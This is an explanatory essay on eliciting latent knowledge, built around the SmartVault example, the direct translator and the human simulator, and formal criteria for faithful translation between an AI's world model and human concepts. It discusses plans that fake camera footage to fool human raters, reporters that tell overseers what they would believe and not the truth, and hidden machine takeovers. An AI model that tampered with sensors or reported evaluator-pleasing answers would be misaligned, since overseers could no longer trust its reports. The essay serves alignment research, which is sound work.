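# Whether a faithful translator from an AI's world model to human concepts must exist, be unique or stay simple

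## The predictor, the reporter and the two ways to answer

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center.

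A model that has learned to predict from raw data may describe the world in variables that match no human concept. Someone then has to find a function that translates its descriptions into human ones. The 2021 report argued that in the worst case this function could be so complicated that ordinary training would instead produce something simpler, a component that outputs whatever a human observer would believe. This argument combines several claims, and separating them requires a careful set-up.

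### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a trained model that uses the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to forecast the footage that would follow. A planner searches many action sequences for one whose forecast looks good. To define "good", people rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings, so the planner can score far more plans than anyone could watch.

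Some robots already use designs of this kind. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that plan by using a video model to forecast the results of candidate actions. These models still produce footage that breaks the laws of physics.

Some of the SmartVault's plans are simple enough for the owner to follow, but many are not, which is both why the system was built and why it causes trouble. Because the score depends only on the footage, a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera show a diamond whatever is in the room, scores as well as one that stops the thief. If such misleading plans exist, a wide enough search will find them, even without any intent to deceive.

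One could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it. A sophisticated enough plan may still defeat the cameras, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an odd and unstable position. They instead want to use what the predictor has already computed. Suppose it correctly forecasts the footage that a doctored camera will show after the thief has left. They argue that it could hardly do so unless its internal state contained some trace of the tampering. This inference is strongest where the footage depends on how the tampering was done. A predictor that had merely learned that the camera nearly always shows a diamond would also forecast a diamond, but its internal state would contain no information about the tampering.

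The facts at issue are latent, meaning that the predictor infers them and no sensor records them directly. To extract them, the report adds a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. In the simplest version, the reporter is a second "head" on the same network. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, but outputs an answer instead of a video. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and the reporter answers "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

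The reporter must learn from examples, and people can only label examples they can judge. The natural approach is to train it on easy cases, such as footage of a vault run by a weak AI, where any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly on these cases will keep doing so when people cannot understand the AI's plans.

### Bayes nets and ontologies

We need some picture of what a reporter reads before we can say what a good one would do. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows for dependence. A small net for the vault might have variables for whether a thief gets in, whether someone has tampered with the camera, whether the diamond is in the room, and what the footage shows. Arrows run from the camera and diamond variables to the footage variable, because the footage depends on both. Each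 variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete combination of values.

To make a forecast, the predictor fixes its inputs, which are the first part of the video and the actions. It then computes the probabilities of all the other variables given these inputs, and reads off those for the second part of the video. Running a net forwards, from causes to effects, is easy because one can draw a value for each variable in turn, starting from the top. Inferring causes from an observation is much harder because many combinations of causes may account for the same footage.

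The report gives the human a Bayes net as well. A person who labels the training data sees both parts of the video and the list of actions, infers the likely values of the hidden variables, and answers from the ones the question concerns. The report says explicitly that this is not a realistic account of minds or neural networks. It defends the simplification on the grounds that a predictor could happen to work this way, and that a method meant to hold even in the worst case should not fail on such a simple example.

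The two nets need not contain the same variables. A model's ontology is the set of variables or categories in which it describes the world, and the report illustrates a difference in ontology with the diamond's position. The human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. Translation is straightforward here. A translator searches the positions for the one that holds a diamond, checks which of the human's options covers it, and sets the human's variable accordingly.

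In harder cases, an AI might describe everything in terms of atoms where people think of solid bodies and fluids, or forecast social trends from principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues say they worry most about a messier case, in which the model's working parts are neither more detailed nor more abstract than human concepts, and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. They point to large language models, in which researchers could find some familiar structures and a great deal that they could not interpret.

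### Two maps from the predictor's model to the human's

Christiano has a compact notation for all this. Write the human's world model as

W = (S, P, Ω, O).

S is the set of possible histories, each a complete course of events, such as a list of objects and how they move over time. P is a probability distribution over these histories, and it covers both how things are likely to start and how they are likely to develop. Ω is the set of possible observations, for instance videos. O is a function from S to Ω that gives, for each history, what an observer would see. The AI's world model is

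W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′).

Ω carries no prime because the two models must account for the same observations. Everything else may differ.

Human language describes human histories, so let Answer(q, p) be the function that takes a question q and a probability distribution p over S and returns a reply in words. For the question "Is there a cat in the room?", it might return "there was until recently, but it has probably left". The AI's beliefs are about S′, so Answer cannot take them directly. The translation map c, a function from S′ to S, converts them into beliefs about S. For example, c might group object-parts into objects or classify plants by the human scheme.

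Usually c discards information. If the predictor tracks bacteria and the human's model doesn't include them, c drops the bacteria and keeps only the fact that Alice is sick. In the human's model, sickness comes and goes for no particular reason.

With c in hand, the answer that people want from the reporter, given observations ω, is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

A faithful translator uses the AI's own model to infer from the observations which histories s′ are likely. It then translates each history into the human's model, keeping its probability, and answers the question there. The 2021 report calls this reporter the direct translator.

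The rival rule leaves out c altogether:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

This is what a person would say after seeing ω, or rather what a person would say who reasoned flawlessly within the human model W. A reporter that follows it is a human simulator. Attached to a predictor, it amounts to a second way of getting from S′ to S, the indirect map

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

Given a history s′ in the AI's model, c* first computes what the camera would show, O′(s′), and then what a human would infer from that. It outputs a probability distribution over human histories, whereas c outputs a single history. More importantly, c* depends on s′ only through O′(s′), so it gives the same output for any two histories that look the same on camera, even if they are very different and the predictor clearly distinguishes them.

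### A real cat and a hacked camera

Suppose an AI system has access to the software of a camera in a room. The observations ω are a log of the system's actions and some footage. The log contains a long run of reads from one location in the camera's memory, which looks harmless to a human. The footage shows a cat on the sofa.

Two of the predictor's histories fit this record. In REAL′, the memory reads did no harm and a cat jumped onto the sofa. In FAKE′, the reads corrupted the camera, which now shows a cat although the room is empty. The human's model also contains both possibilities, as REAL and FAKE, because people know that cameras can malfunction or be hacked. But it lacks the mechanism by which the memory reads cause the corruption, so in that model a hack is no likelier after those reads than at any other time.

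The two rules can give different answers, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that, given the log but before the footage comes in, the human's P assigns 0.01 to REAL and 0.00001 to FAKE, while the predictor's P′ assigns 0.01 to REAL′ and 0.8 to FAKE′. In both models, the remaining probability goes to histories in which the footage shows no cat, and the footage rules those out. REAL is then about 99.9% likely under P (0.01 against 0.00001), while FAKE′ is about 98.8% likely under P′ (0.8 against 0.01).

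When asked whether there is a cat in the room, IntendedAnswer translates the predictor's conclusion into the human's model, gets a 98.8% probability for FAKE, and replies that there is almost certainly no cat. HumanAnswer, asked the same question, works from a 99.9% probability for REAL and replies that there is a cat.

The maps by themselves show where the disagreement comes from:

| History in the predictor's model | Under c | Under c* |
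|---|---|---|
| REAL′: a cat on the sofa, a working camera | REAL | REAL, with probability 99.9% |
| FAKE′: an empty room, a hacked camera | FAKE | REAL, with probability 99.9% |

The right-hand column would stay the same even if the predictor became completely certain of the hack, because c* does not use that certainty. More careful human labellers would not help either, because the 99.9% is already the result of perfect reasoning from P. Different observations would help. If the hack had left a visible flicker in the footage, O′(FAKE′) would no longer equal O′(REAL′), and a human who saw the flicker might well conclude that someone had interfered with the camera. The two reporters would then give the same answer, and both would be right. People can label cases confidently when they can tell what happened, and in those cases the two rules agree, so a reporter following either rule can perform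 well in training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally restates the contrast as one between an honest agent and an agent that simulates its evaluator. But the questions in that paper refer to variables in one shared causal model, so nothing needs translating.

### Earlier statements of the problem

Before the SmartVault example, de Blanc (2011) studied a similar translation problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the model in which its programmers defined that goal. He proposed a map φ from the states of the new model to probability distributions over the states of the old one, chosen so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible and both made similar predictions about the agent's sensors. In his example, an agent wants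 to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor of four squares, then learns that there are five. The best φ from ten runs of his search maps each end to the corresponding end and divides the new middle square almost evenly between the two old interior squares, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. The search also settled on worse maps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the problem on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment and other subjects. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines programmers who want an AI to make diamonds and can define a diamond exactly, as carbon atoms each bound to four others. If they are given an arbitrary program that predicts a webcam's output well, they still have no general rule for finding what represents diamonds inside it, because they only know the meaning of the predicted webcam data. Rewarding the AI for pictures of diamonds doesn't solve this,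 because the AI can seize control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

A companion article, Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), draws a contrast similar to the one between the two reporters. In its example, one person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The presses are meant to teach the AI what a strawberry is, but they fit the concept "whatever makes this person press the button" at least as well, and that concept also covers a good plastic imitation.

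Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) poses the question in its most general form, asking which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Some latent variables may have no counterpart. For example, someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy even if "ghost" refers to nothing in the world or in an accurate model of it.

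### Four questions about c

Wentworth's "if any" raises the first question about the translation map, which is whether it exists. The notation includes c without showing that it exists. Christiano and colleagues concede that they can't explain precisely why one should expect such functions to exist. They rely on the intuition that two models that predict the same reality well must each correspond to it somehow.

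Even if a suitable map exists, it may not be the only one that fits. If several maps agree with everything people can check but disagree about the hacked camera, finding one of them does little to show which is right about the camera.

The description length of c, the number of bits in its shortest specification, also matters. Designers can add a regulariser to training, which is a penalty that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A penalty on complexity is a natural one to try, but it helps only if the faithful translator is simpler than the human simulator, which needs the human's P and O but not c.

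Even if c is short, running it may take a lot of computation. The rule for locating the diamond fits in a few lines, but if the predictor has a variable at every point in space, the rule may have to check an enormous number of positions to produce an answer.

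## What counts as a faithful translation

Some function from the predictor's histories to the human's always exists, since one could send every history in S′ to the same history in S, but that function isn't a translation in any useful sense. Whether a faithful translator exists therefore depends on what a translation has to preserve. There are several possible standards, and the hacked camera is a good test of each. Under a sensible standard, c should count as faithful, since it sends FAKE′ (an empty room and a hacked camera) to FAKE, and c* should not, since it sends FAKE′ almost entirely to REAL.

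### Agreement with what people believe

The simplest standard is agreement with human labels, but it cannot distinguish the two maps on cases that people can judge. If people also label the undetectable hack, they say there is a cat, so c* scores higher by this standard.

Properties other than truth can fit a set of labels very well. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss probes, small models that read a language model's internal state and classify sentences as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell's probes scored over 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. A reporter may also get its labels right without reading the predictor's conclusions. The main point of the forum post *Clarifying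 what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) is that if a reporter works out easy answers for itself, there is no reason to expect it to succeed on questions harder than those it trained on.

A second standard is that the translated beliefs match the human's own probabilities. This is worse than it sounds. In the camera example, the human simulator reports the human's own 0.1% chance of a hack and the faithful translator reports 98.8%, so the standard penalises the faithful translator for passing on what the predictor has worked out. Nor does averaging over many cases help. If both models assign the same probability P(ω) to each possible piece of footage, the human simulator's average answer is

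Σ P(ω) P(s | ω) = P(s),

which is exactly what the human believed to begin with.

Christiano and colleagues consider looser versions, in which the reporter only has to be consistent with some of people's beliefs, for instance that objects tend to stay where they are, or that some conditional probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Looser constraints allow the predictor to be more accurate than people, but they also allow c*. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the right consistency condition may not involve probabilities.

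### Agreement with how the world changes

A third standard looks at the dynamics. Let T′ move the predictor's model forward one moment and let T do the same for the human's. (Here s′ is the state of the world at one moment, not a whole history.) The translation commutes with the dynamics if

c(T′(s′)) = T(c(s′)),

so that stepping forward and then translating gives the same result as translating and then stepping forward.

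De Blanc proposes an approximate version that runs in both directions. He uses one map, φ, from the new model to the old, and another, φ⁻¹, from the old to the new, though φ⁻¹ need not be a true inverse. To predict a step in one model, he translates its state into the other, steps forward there, and translates the result back. This is called bisimulation, meaning that each model can be used in place of the other. He scores the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. He then adds similar terms for what the sensors show and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. He designed the method to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states.

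Christiano and colleagues point out that this criterion rewards mapping a faked state to the state it resembles. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the hack is stable, so FAKE′ is always followed by FAKE′, and a real cat on a sofa stays put in both models. In the human's model, a faulty camera might show a cat, but nothing would keep up the illusion. The model therefore predicts that a faulty camera showing a cat will next show static with probability 0.999 and a cat again with probability 0.001. Both models also have a persistent state for a faulty camera showing static.

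The sensors show a cat in FAKE′, REAL and FAKE, so the sensor part of the score is the same whether FAKE′ maps to REAL or to FAKE.

If φ sends FAKE′ to FAKE, the human's dynamics give a probability of only 0.001 to what happens at the next time step, a penalty of log₂(1000), or about 10 bits. If φ sends FAKE′ to REAL, the human's dynamics correctly predict another moment of cat footage.

The wrong map incurs a penalty in the inverse direction. It sends both REAL′ and FAKE′ to REAL, so REAL alone doesn't determine which of them φ⁻¹ should restore. Splitting the probability evenly adds a penalty of one bit for each, or two bits in total. The remaining terms are about the same for both maps, so the wrong map still scores much better overall.

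The faithful translation loses because the human's theory of broken cameras is poor, and the criterion penalizes the translation for that. The problem gets worse as the fake gets better. A fake that is eventually exposed is easier to handle. If the thief has put a painted screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips, mapping the earlier states to REAL predicts the wrong future. De Blanc never claimed to have a worst-case solution. He called his method ad hoc and said it was not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

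### Agreement under interventions

Watching the two models run may not distinguish a real cat from a perfect fake, but intervening might. Research on causal abstraction studies when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern use a function τ from detailed states to coarse ones, which also determines which detailed interventions correspond to which coarse ones. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes the condition for a correct summary. For every allowed intervention, intervening in the detailed model and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the situation and the intervention first and then running the coarse model. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) starts from the same requirement, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still uses it as the test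 for a learned abstraction.

The human simulator fails this standard. In the predictor's model, repairing the camera in FAKE′ reveals an empty room. c translates FAKE′ as FAKE, where the repair also reveals an empty room in the human's model. c* translates FAKE′ as REAL, where the camera already works, so the repair changes nothing, the cat remains, and the two routes give different results.

c can fail too. If someone forces the long run of memory reads, the camera becomes corrupted in the predictor's model, while nothing in particular happens in the human's model. One could disallow this intervention. Beckers and Halpern do something similar with an object whose velocity, height and mass determine its energy. The coarse model of energy becomes a valid abstraction once they rule out interventions on mass. But someone has to decide which interventions to rule out and which change to the predictor's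 internal variables counts as repairing the camera. τ fixes that correspondence, so one cannot look it up before having the translation, which is an obstacle for training schemes that rely on interventions.

### Translating by way of reality

Christiano and colleagues have a less formal standard in mind, based on their intuition that both models correspond to reality in some way. The faithful translator should map the predictor's model to reality, and then reality to the human's model. FAKE′ corresponds to a real hacked camera, and so does the human's idea of a hacked camera, so the translator should map FAKE′ to FAKE, even though people have false beliefs about how often cameras get hacked.

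This standard gives the right verdict for the right reason, but nobody can compute it, because it includes no method for finding either correspondence. The 2021 report can apply it exactly only in an invented world where both correspondences are known. The example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imagined humans see only total cell counts and think in terms of moving objects, and each kind of object is a certain pattern of cells.

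In economics, *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2025) makes part of this idea precise for two agents whose languages divide up the possibilities differently. A consistent translation between the languages must respect logical relations and lose no more precision than necessary. For languages closed under arbitrary "and" and "or", the paper proves that such a translation exists exactly when one can read both languages as partial descriptions of a single joint space of states. That space stands in for reality but need not be the actual world, since the proof builds it out of the translation. A dictionary that swapped "heads" and "tails" throughout would still satisfy the conditions.

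### What a translation may leave out

Guerdjikova and colleagues also give an example of an inexact translation. One speaker describes oil prices in steps of 10 dollars and another in steps of 100 yuan, with 100 yuan assumed to equal 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means 75 to 105 dollars, which the first speaker cannot express exactly. The narrowest range the first speaker can express that covers it is 70 to 110 dollars, and the widest that fits inside it is 80 to 100.

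Alice's bacteria are a similar case. "Alice is sick" is the strongest human statement implied by her having them, but no human statement implies that she has them, because being sick doesn't imply having those particular bacteria. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria that will never make her ill, it is unclear whether c should round this to "sick" or "not sick". And if people had no concept of sickness, her cough would just be noise to them.

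Christiano and colleagues accept these losses because they aim only for narrow elicitation. They want correct answers to questions that already mean something to people, in cases where anyone who understood what had happened would find the answer unambiguous. The reporter doesn't have to teach new concepts or settle borderline cases. It can attribute an event to chance if the human's model treats the event's causes as chance.

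The reporter must not, however, endorse a false explanation that people do understand. Suppose the predictor represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The reporter should answer yes, although nothing in the predictor's model stays the same, because "the same chair" is how people explain why it looks the same. But if someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, the reporter should not say that the chair has just been standing there, even if the swap used physics that nobody understands.

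The case is subtler when tiny machines interfere with Bob's brain. If they nudge his neurons so that he picks 7 as a random number, "it was random" is an acceptable explanation, since people had no better one anyway. If they have replaced the part of his brain that remembers capitals and make him say "Paris", it is wrong to say that he answered from what he learned at school.

A reporter may be asked about a human concept that belongs to a partly false theory. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma causes flu, asking questions of an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the only way people have of explaining such clusters, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real causes these clusters and "miasma" is the closest human word for it. If a bioterrorist instead poisoned everyone on the guest list,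 people might again infer miasma, but the reporter should say there was none, because the usual cause was absent.

So the translation keeps miasma's role in explaining outbreaks but drops the idea that bad air causes them. A question about the air itself, such as whether the miasma had a smell, may have no good answer. Christiano and colleagues expect fuzzy boundaries here and say they would never accept a case about miasma as a convincing counterexample to a training method.

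### When a model knows that its answer is wrong

A reporter's false answer is a translation failure only if the predictor's world model contained the correct answer. Otherwise, the reporter may have correctly translated the predictor's mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore need to explain when a model contains the correct answer, and they offer a list of informal signs.

Some of these conditions concern the question, which must be about something definite in the world, called Z. The model's answer must be very different from the right one. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must also represent how people use the relevant words, accurately enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases.

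The other conditions concern the computation. Good predictions must depend on Z. Some internal feature must reliably track Z, and that tracking must be part of why the model predicts well. On the input in question, that feature must also make the model's output score much better than it would have if the model's answer had been true.

The hacked camera meets the last condition if the question is whether anyone tampered with it. If the memory reads had done no harm, the footage would probably have shown an empty room, and a forecast of a cat would have scored badly. For the question of whether there is a cat, the result depends on which counterfactual one chooses, and the condition mentions only "some kind of counterfactual". In a world with a real cat on the sofa, for example, the same forecast would have scored just as well.

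The paper has no formal definition of knowledge, and its authors don't expect one until someone has solved the problem. None of the signs of knowledge is strictly necessary, and a model might show all of them without intuitively knowing anything. The final test is human judgement, which the authors call unsatisfying. They argue that the training methods proposed so far fail so obviously that a definition would change nothing.

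Herrmann and Levinstein give a stricter account of belief in language models. They too want the model to use the representation in producing its output, but they also want the representation to be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects. They would not count one that people cannot readily interpret or measure, which excludes the case Christiano and colleagues fear most, in which the predictor has the relevant information but only an extremely complicated c could read it.

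### Events beyond human concepts

The information that c discards could be exactly what people need. In Christiano's example, an AI's plan involves building tiny machines. Translated into human terms, the plan seems to leave people in charge, but the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from such machines actually control the future.

He at first expected this to be a severe problem but later came to think it probably isn't. He argues that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. People mainly need to stay safe, think things through properly, and have AI systems preserve their options in the meantime. They can leave learning about the machines to their wiser future selves. The machines could undermine this plan only by disturbing people's thinking in some way that human concepts can describe.

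Suppose the machines slightly bias neural events that people regard as random, so that people eventually decide to make more paperclips. Each translated event looks like noise, but a long run of them favours decisions to make more paperclips. An AI that knows this could report the bias without explaining the machines.

One objection is that the AI may look only a few weeks ahead, while the effect takes decades. Christiano replies that an AI that causes the harm, or could prevent it, must reason about the long run in some way, perhaps very abstractly, and that people need access to that reasoning. If the reasoning happens inside computers made of tiny machines, the AI must either simulate those computers or have some general grasp of what they will do. He holds this view tentatively, and it assumes that people's own AI systems can keep up with the dangerous one.

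The 2021 report concedes that narrow elicitation alone would not expose the bias, because the method cannot be used to distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. It suggests comparing possible worlds instead. For example, a brilliant marketer might pick a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to paperclips. Nothing along the way looks wrong. But this person would have been equally happy to watch many other advertisements, and after almost any of those they would have become someone who thinks little of paperclips.

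Averaging of this kind can also mislead. Suppose people stay sane only in the air they evolved to breathe, and most other mixtures slowly derange them without obvious symptoms. Derangement would then count as the normal outcome of careful thought in an average over possible atmospheres. The proposed remedy is to favour conditions like those people are adapted to, but the method is presented as unproven, partly because the AI may be unable to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

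Machines that lie dormant until they can take over are a harder test. If someone asks today whether people are in control, a reporter that uses c may well answer yes. People understand what it means to lose control, so they could learn of the danger in advance if the predictor forecasts it and someone asks about the future, not just the present. Christiano's reply covers an AI that planned the takeover or could have stopped it. It doesn't cover a predictor that represents the machines in detail but hasn't computed what they will do, because that predictor contains no forecast of the takeover for a translator to report.

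## Whether a faithful translator has to exist

The dormant machines are one case where the predictor's state lacks a fact that people care about. No faithful translator can supply such a fact, however well someone trains the reporter. How often this happens depends on how much of the world a model must represent to predict well.

### Composing two correspondences

Translating by way of reality also gives an argument that a translation map exists. The AI's model and the human one both predict well because each has some real correspondence with the same world, so composing the two correspondences gives the map c. Christiano and colleagues sketch this argument in a footnote, where they admit they have "no precise way" of saying what the translating functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist".

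The premise that both models predict well is only partly true of people, who don't know what the memory reads do. This weakens the argument only somewhat, because someone with a poor understanding of hacked cameras can still mean hacked cameras when they say "hacked cameras".

The premise that good prediction comes from a correspondence with reality is harder to fault, but that correspondence may cover only part of reality. A tide table forecasts the water level in a harbour very accurately, and a street map of the same town is just as accurate about the streets, but nobody can work out the street names from the tide table. The predictor's correspondence with reality can be composed with the human one only if the predictor's model covers the part of the world that the human concept picks out.

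Another doubt is about the middle term, reality, because composing the two correspondences requires describing it in some vocabulary. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* discusses an imaginary interpreter who knows all the physical facts and looks for the correspondence between a language and those facts. Demski objects that such an interpreter would see reality without any descriptive language in between, and that it is unclear what this would mean. The argument probably needs only a description detailed enough for both models to be summaries of it, and this need not be the only correct one.

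Given such a description, one can say exactly when the composition works. Let R(s′) be the set of real situations that fit the predictor's history s′, and let h(r) be the correct human description of a real situation r. Then c(s′) is a single human history if

h(r) is the same for every r in R(s′).

Models leave things out, so R(s′) usually contains many situations. This is not a problem if they differ only in ways the human's model also leaves out. If they differ in the value of h, a translator can at best give probabilities for the different values.

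### Coarse summaries and scattered variables

The condition is easy to meet when the predictor's model is very detailed. For example, the predictor might model atoms while the human thinks in terms of solid bodies. Except in borderline cases, the arrangement of atoms determines whether there is a diamond in the room, so the human variable is a coarse summary of the predictor's variables.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which aliens who simulate our universe give us the code, together with the program that renders it as video. Our civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code unaided. They think the right correspondence between the code and everyday life might be obvious once someone thought of it. Even if it isn't obvious, the translator exists in this case, because a simulation that contains everything that happens to people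 must determine the answer to every factual question people can ask about it.

A human variable can also be spread over many of the predictor's variables, none of which gives any information about it alone. The 2021 report mentions a translator that tests for a diamond by checking whether the 38th and the 187th nodes of the predictor's net are equal. Suppose each node is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whether or not there is a diamond. Then either node alone gives no information about the diamond, but the two together determine whether it is there. The same can happen with 1,000 nodes if the diamond is present exactly when their sum is even, in which case someone who reads only 999 of them may learn nothing about it.

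The messy mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues most could be of this kind. They mention models that mix beliefs about the world with heuristics about how to think, or that reason directly from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. In such a model, c may be very hard to find and very long to write down, but it still exists if the state as a whole determines the answer.

### A real diamond and a perfect fake

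Translation becomes a problem when the predictor's state doesn't determine the answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 nights at the vault have produced identical records so far. On 900 of them the diamond is real, and on the other 100 someone has replaced it with a fake that no later observation will reveal. Identical records put the predictor in identical states, so a reporter that reads those states has to give the same answer on all 1,000 nights. The best answer is a 90% probability that the diamond is real.

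So far the predictor is ignorant only in the ordinary way, like anyone else who sees only the record. Suppose the early footage also shows a van belonging to a firm that makes replicas on each of the 100 nights with a fake, and no van on the other nights. The record is now enough to answer the question. But the van never returns, and whether it came has no effect on anything the sensors register later.

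A predictor can forget the van without losing any accuracy. The general result is due to Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *Computational Mechanics* (2001). They consider a process that produces a sequence of symbols, and they group two pasts together when both give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂).

They call these groups causal states, and they prove that knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. They measure how much memory a set of states takes up by its entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record which state the process is in. Among all sets of states that predict as well as the causal states, the causal states have the lowest entropy. Any such set with equally low entropy is the same as the causal states, except possibly for pasts that have probability zero. *What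 Is a Macrostate?* restates the result by describing the causal states as the coarsest division of pasts that still gives optimal predictions.

The nights with the van and the nights without it have the same future, so they belong to one causal state. If these 1,000 nights were all there was to remember, keeping the two groups apart would cost

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of memory and would not improve a single forecast. An ideally compressed predictor therefore merges them. No function of the merged state can do better than "90%", even though the footage once showed which nights had the fake.

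Of the records that lead to the state, 90% involve a real diamond. The state doesn't even contain that figure, so a reporter would have to learn it from somewhere else.

### How far the example reaches

The example shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a translator for every question, but real predictors may still contain the answers. Only a minimal predictor has to merge the two groups of nights, and nothing makes a trained network minimal. A larger network may store information about the van even if it doesn't improve the network's predictions.

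A reporter that can read every layer of the network can read the layers closest to the input, which still contain the footage of the van. Whenever the recording settles the question, there is a function from those layers to the right answer. But a reporter that used this function would be inferring the answer from the raw footage, not translating anything the predictor had concluded.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that if a set of states predicts as well as possible, each of its states lies inside a single causal state, ignoring pasts of probability zero. So there is always a function from the states of an optimal predictor to the causal states, however strange the predictor's internal variables are. If no record on which the true answer to a question is "yes" has the same future as a record on which it is "no", the causal state determines the answer, and a translator for that question must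 exist.

This theorem proves that a function exists, but only for facts that affect later observations, and it puts no bound on the function's complexity. It also shows where the composition argument can fail. The predictor's states can always be mapped to the causal states, but the causal states can be mapped to the human's concepts only if situations that share a causal state also fall under the same concepts. "Real diamond" and "perfect fake" don't meet this condition, because they are different concepts that apply within the same causal state.

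The theorems also assume a stationary process, one whose statistics don't change over time, and they don't include actions. The SmartVault's predictor, however, takes a plan as input. The natural extension is that the predictor can merge two records only if they lead to the same forecasts under every plan it might have to evaluate. This makes perfect fakes much rarer. If one possible plan sends the stone to a jeweller, a predictor that had merged the records would always give a 10% chance of the verdict "fake", whereas one that had kept the information about the van would predict the verdict with certainty in each case.

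Under the usual logarithmic score, remembering the van improves prediction by 0.47 bits per visit to the jeweller. If one training episode in 1,000 includes such a visit, the average gain is about 0.0005 bits per episode, and the model may well never learn to remember the van.

The length of the forecasts matters too. Causal states have to predict futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a model that only has to predict a fixed number of steps ahead can be simpler, because it can merge pasts whose futures differ only after that. If the fake turns yellow after a year but the predictor only forecasts the next day, keeping track of the van still doesn't improve its forecasts.

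### Variables that prediction does not need

In the merged example, the predictor may at least have diamonds in its model. But a predictor may also leave out a human variable entirely, like the AI that forecasts social trends without reference to any individual's beliefs.

Christiano and colleagues think one could still translate that AI's principles into predictions about individuals, and they expect the AI to be good at predicting what individual people say. Whether that is enough depends on the question. Suppose the AI tracks only how many of a town's 1,000 inhabitants believe a rumour, and the number is 600. The statement "most people in the town believe it" is a simple function of the AI's state, but "Alice believes it" is not, because the total is 600 whether or not she is among them. With nothing else to go on, the probability that she believes it is 60%.

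If the AI must also predict what Alice will say tomorrow, its state has to contain information about her, which will usually reflect her belief. But if she hides the belief and never acts on it, even a perfect forecast of everything she says and does may not determine what she thinks.

A model that has no variable for a concept may still contain information about it. Christiano and colleagues consider a scheme in which people change their own model of the world in whatever way gives the best predictions. In the worst case, they say, the best model no longer has familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber", or it has them with changed meanings, which is at least as bad. People who adopted it could then label only the observations themselves.

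That is a serious problem for the scheme, but a translator may still exist. A model of atoms has no node for diamonds either, yet it contains enough information to locate every diamond. A translator is impossible only if the new model has lost the information along with the node.

### When tampering must leave a trace

Christiano and colleagues write that if the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering "must be reflected somehow" in its net. This claim depends largely on the word "because", which stipulates that the forecast comes about through the tampering. If we don't know how training shaped a predictor, we still have to ask whether accurate forecasts require a trace of the tampering in its net.

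The hacked camera example is mixed evidence on whether a faithful translation has to exist. After the long run of memory reads, the predictor assigns cat footage a probability of 81%, nearly all of it from the hack. If the figure would be 1% without the reads, an accurate predictor has to distinguish records with the reads from records without them. But that distinction could amount to no more than "expect a cat on screen".

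In a different record, the owner might have just carried a cat towards the room, and cat footage might again be 81% likely. If the forecasts from the two records also agreed in every later detail, under every plan, the predictor could use the same state for both, and a reporter reading that state could not tell whether there was a hack or a real cat.

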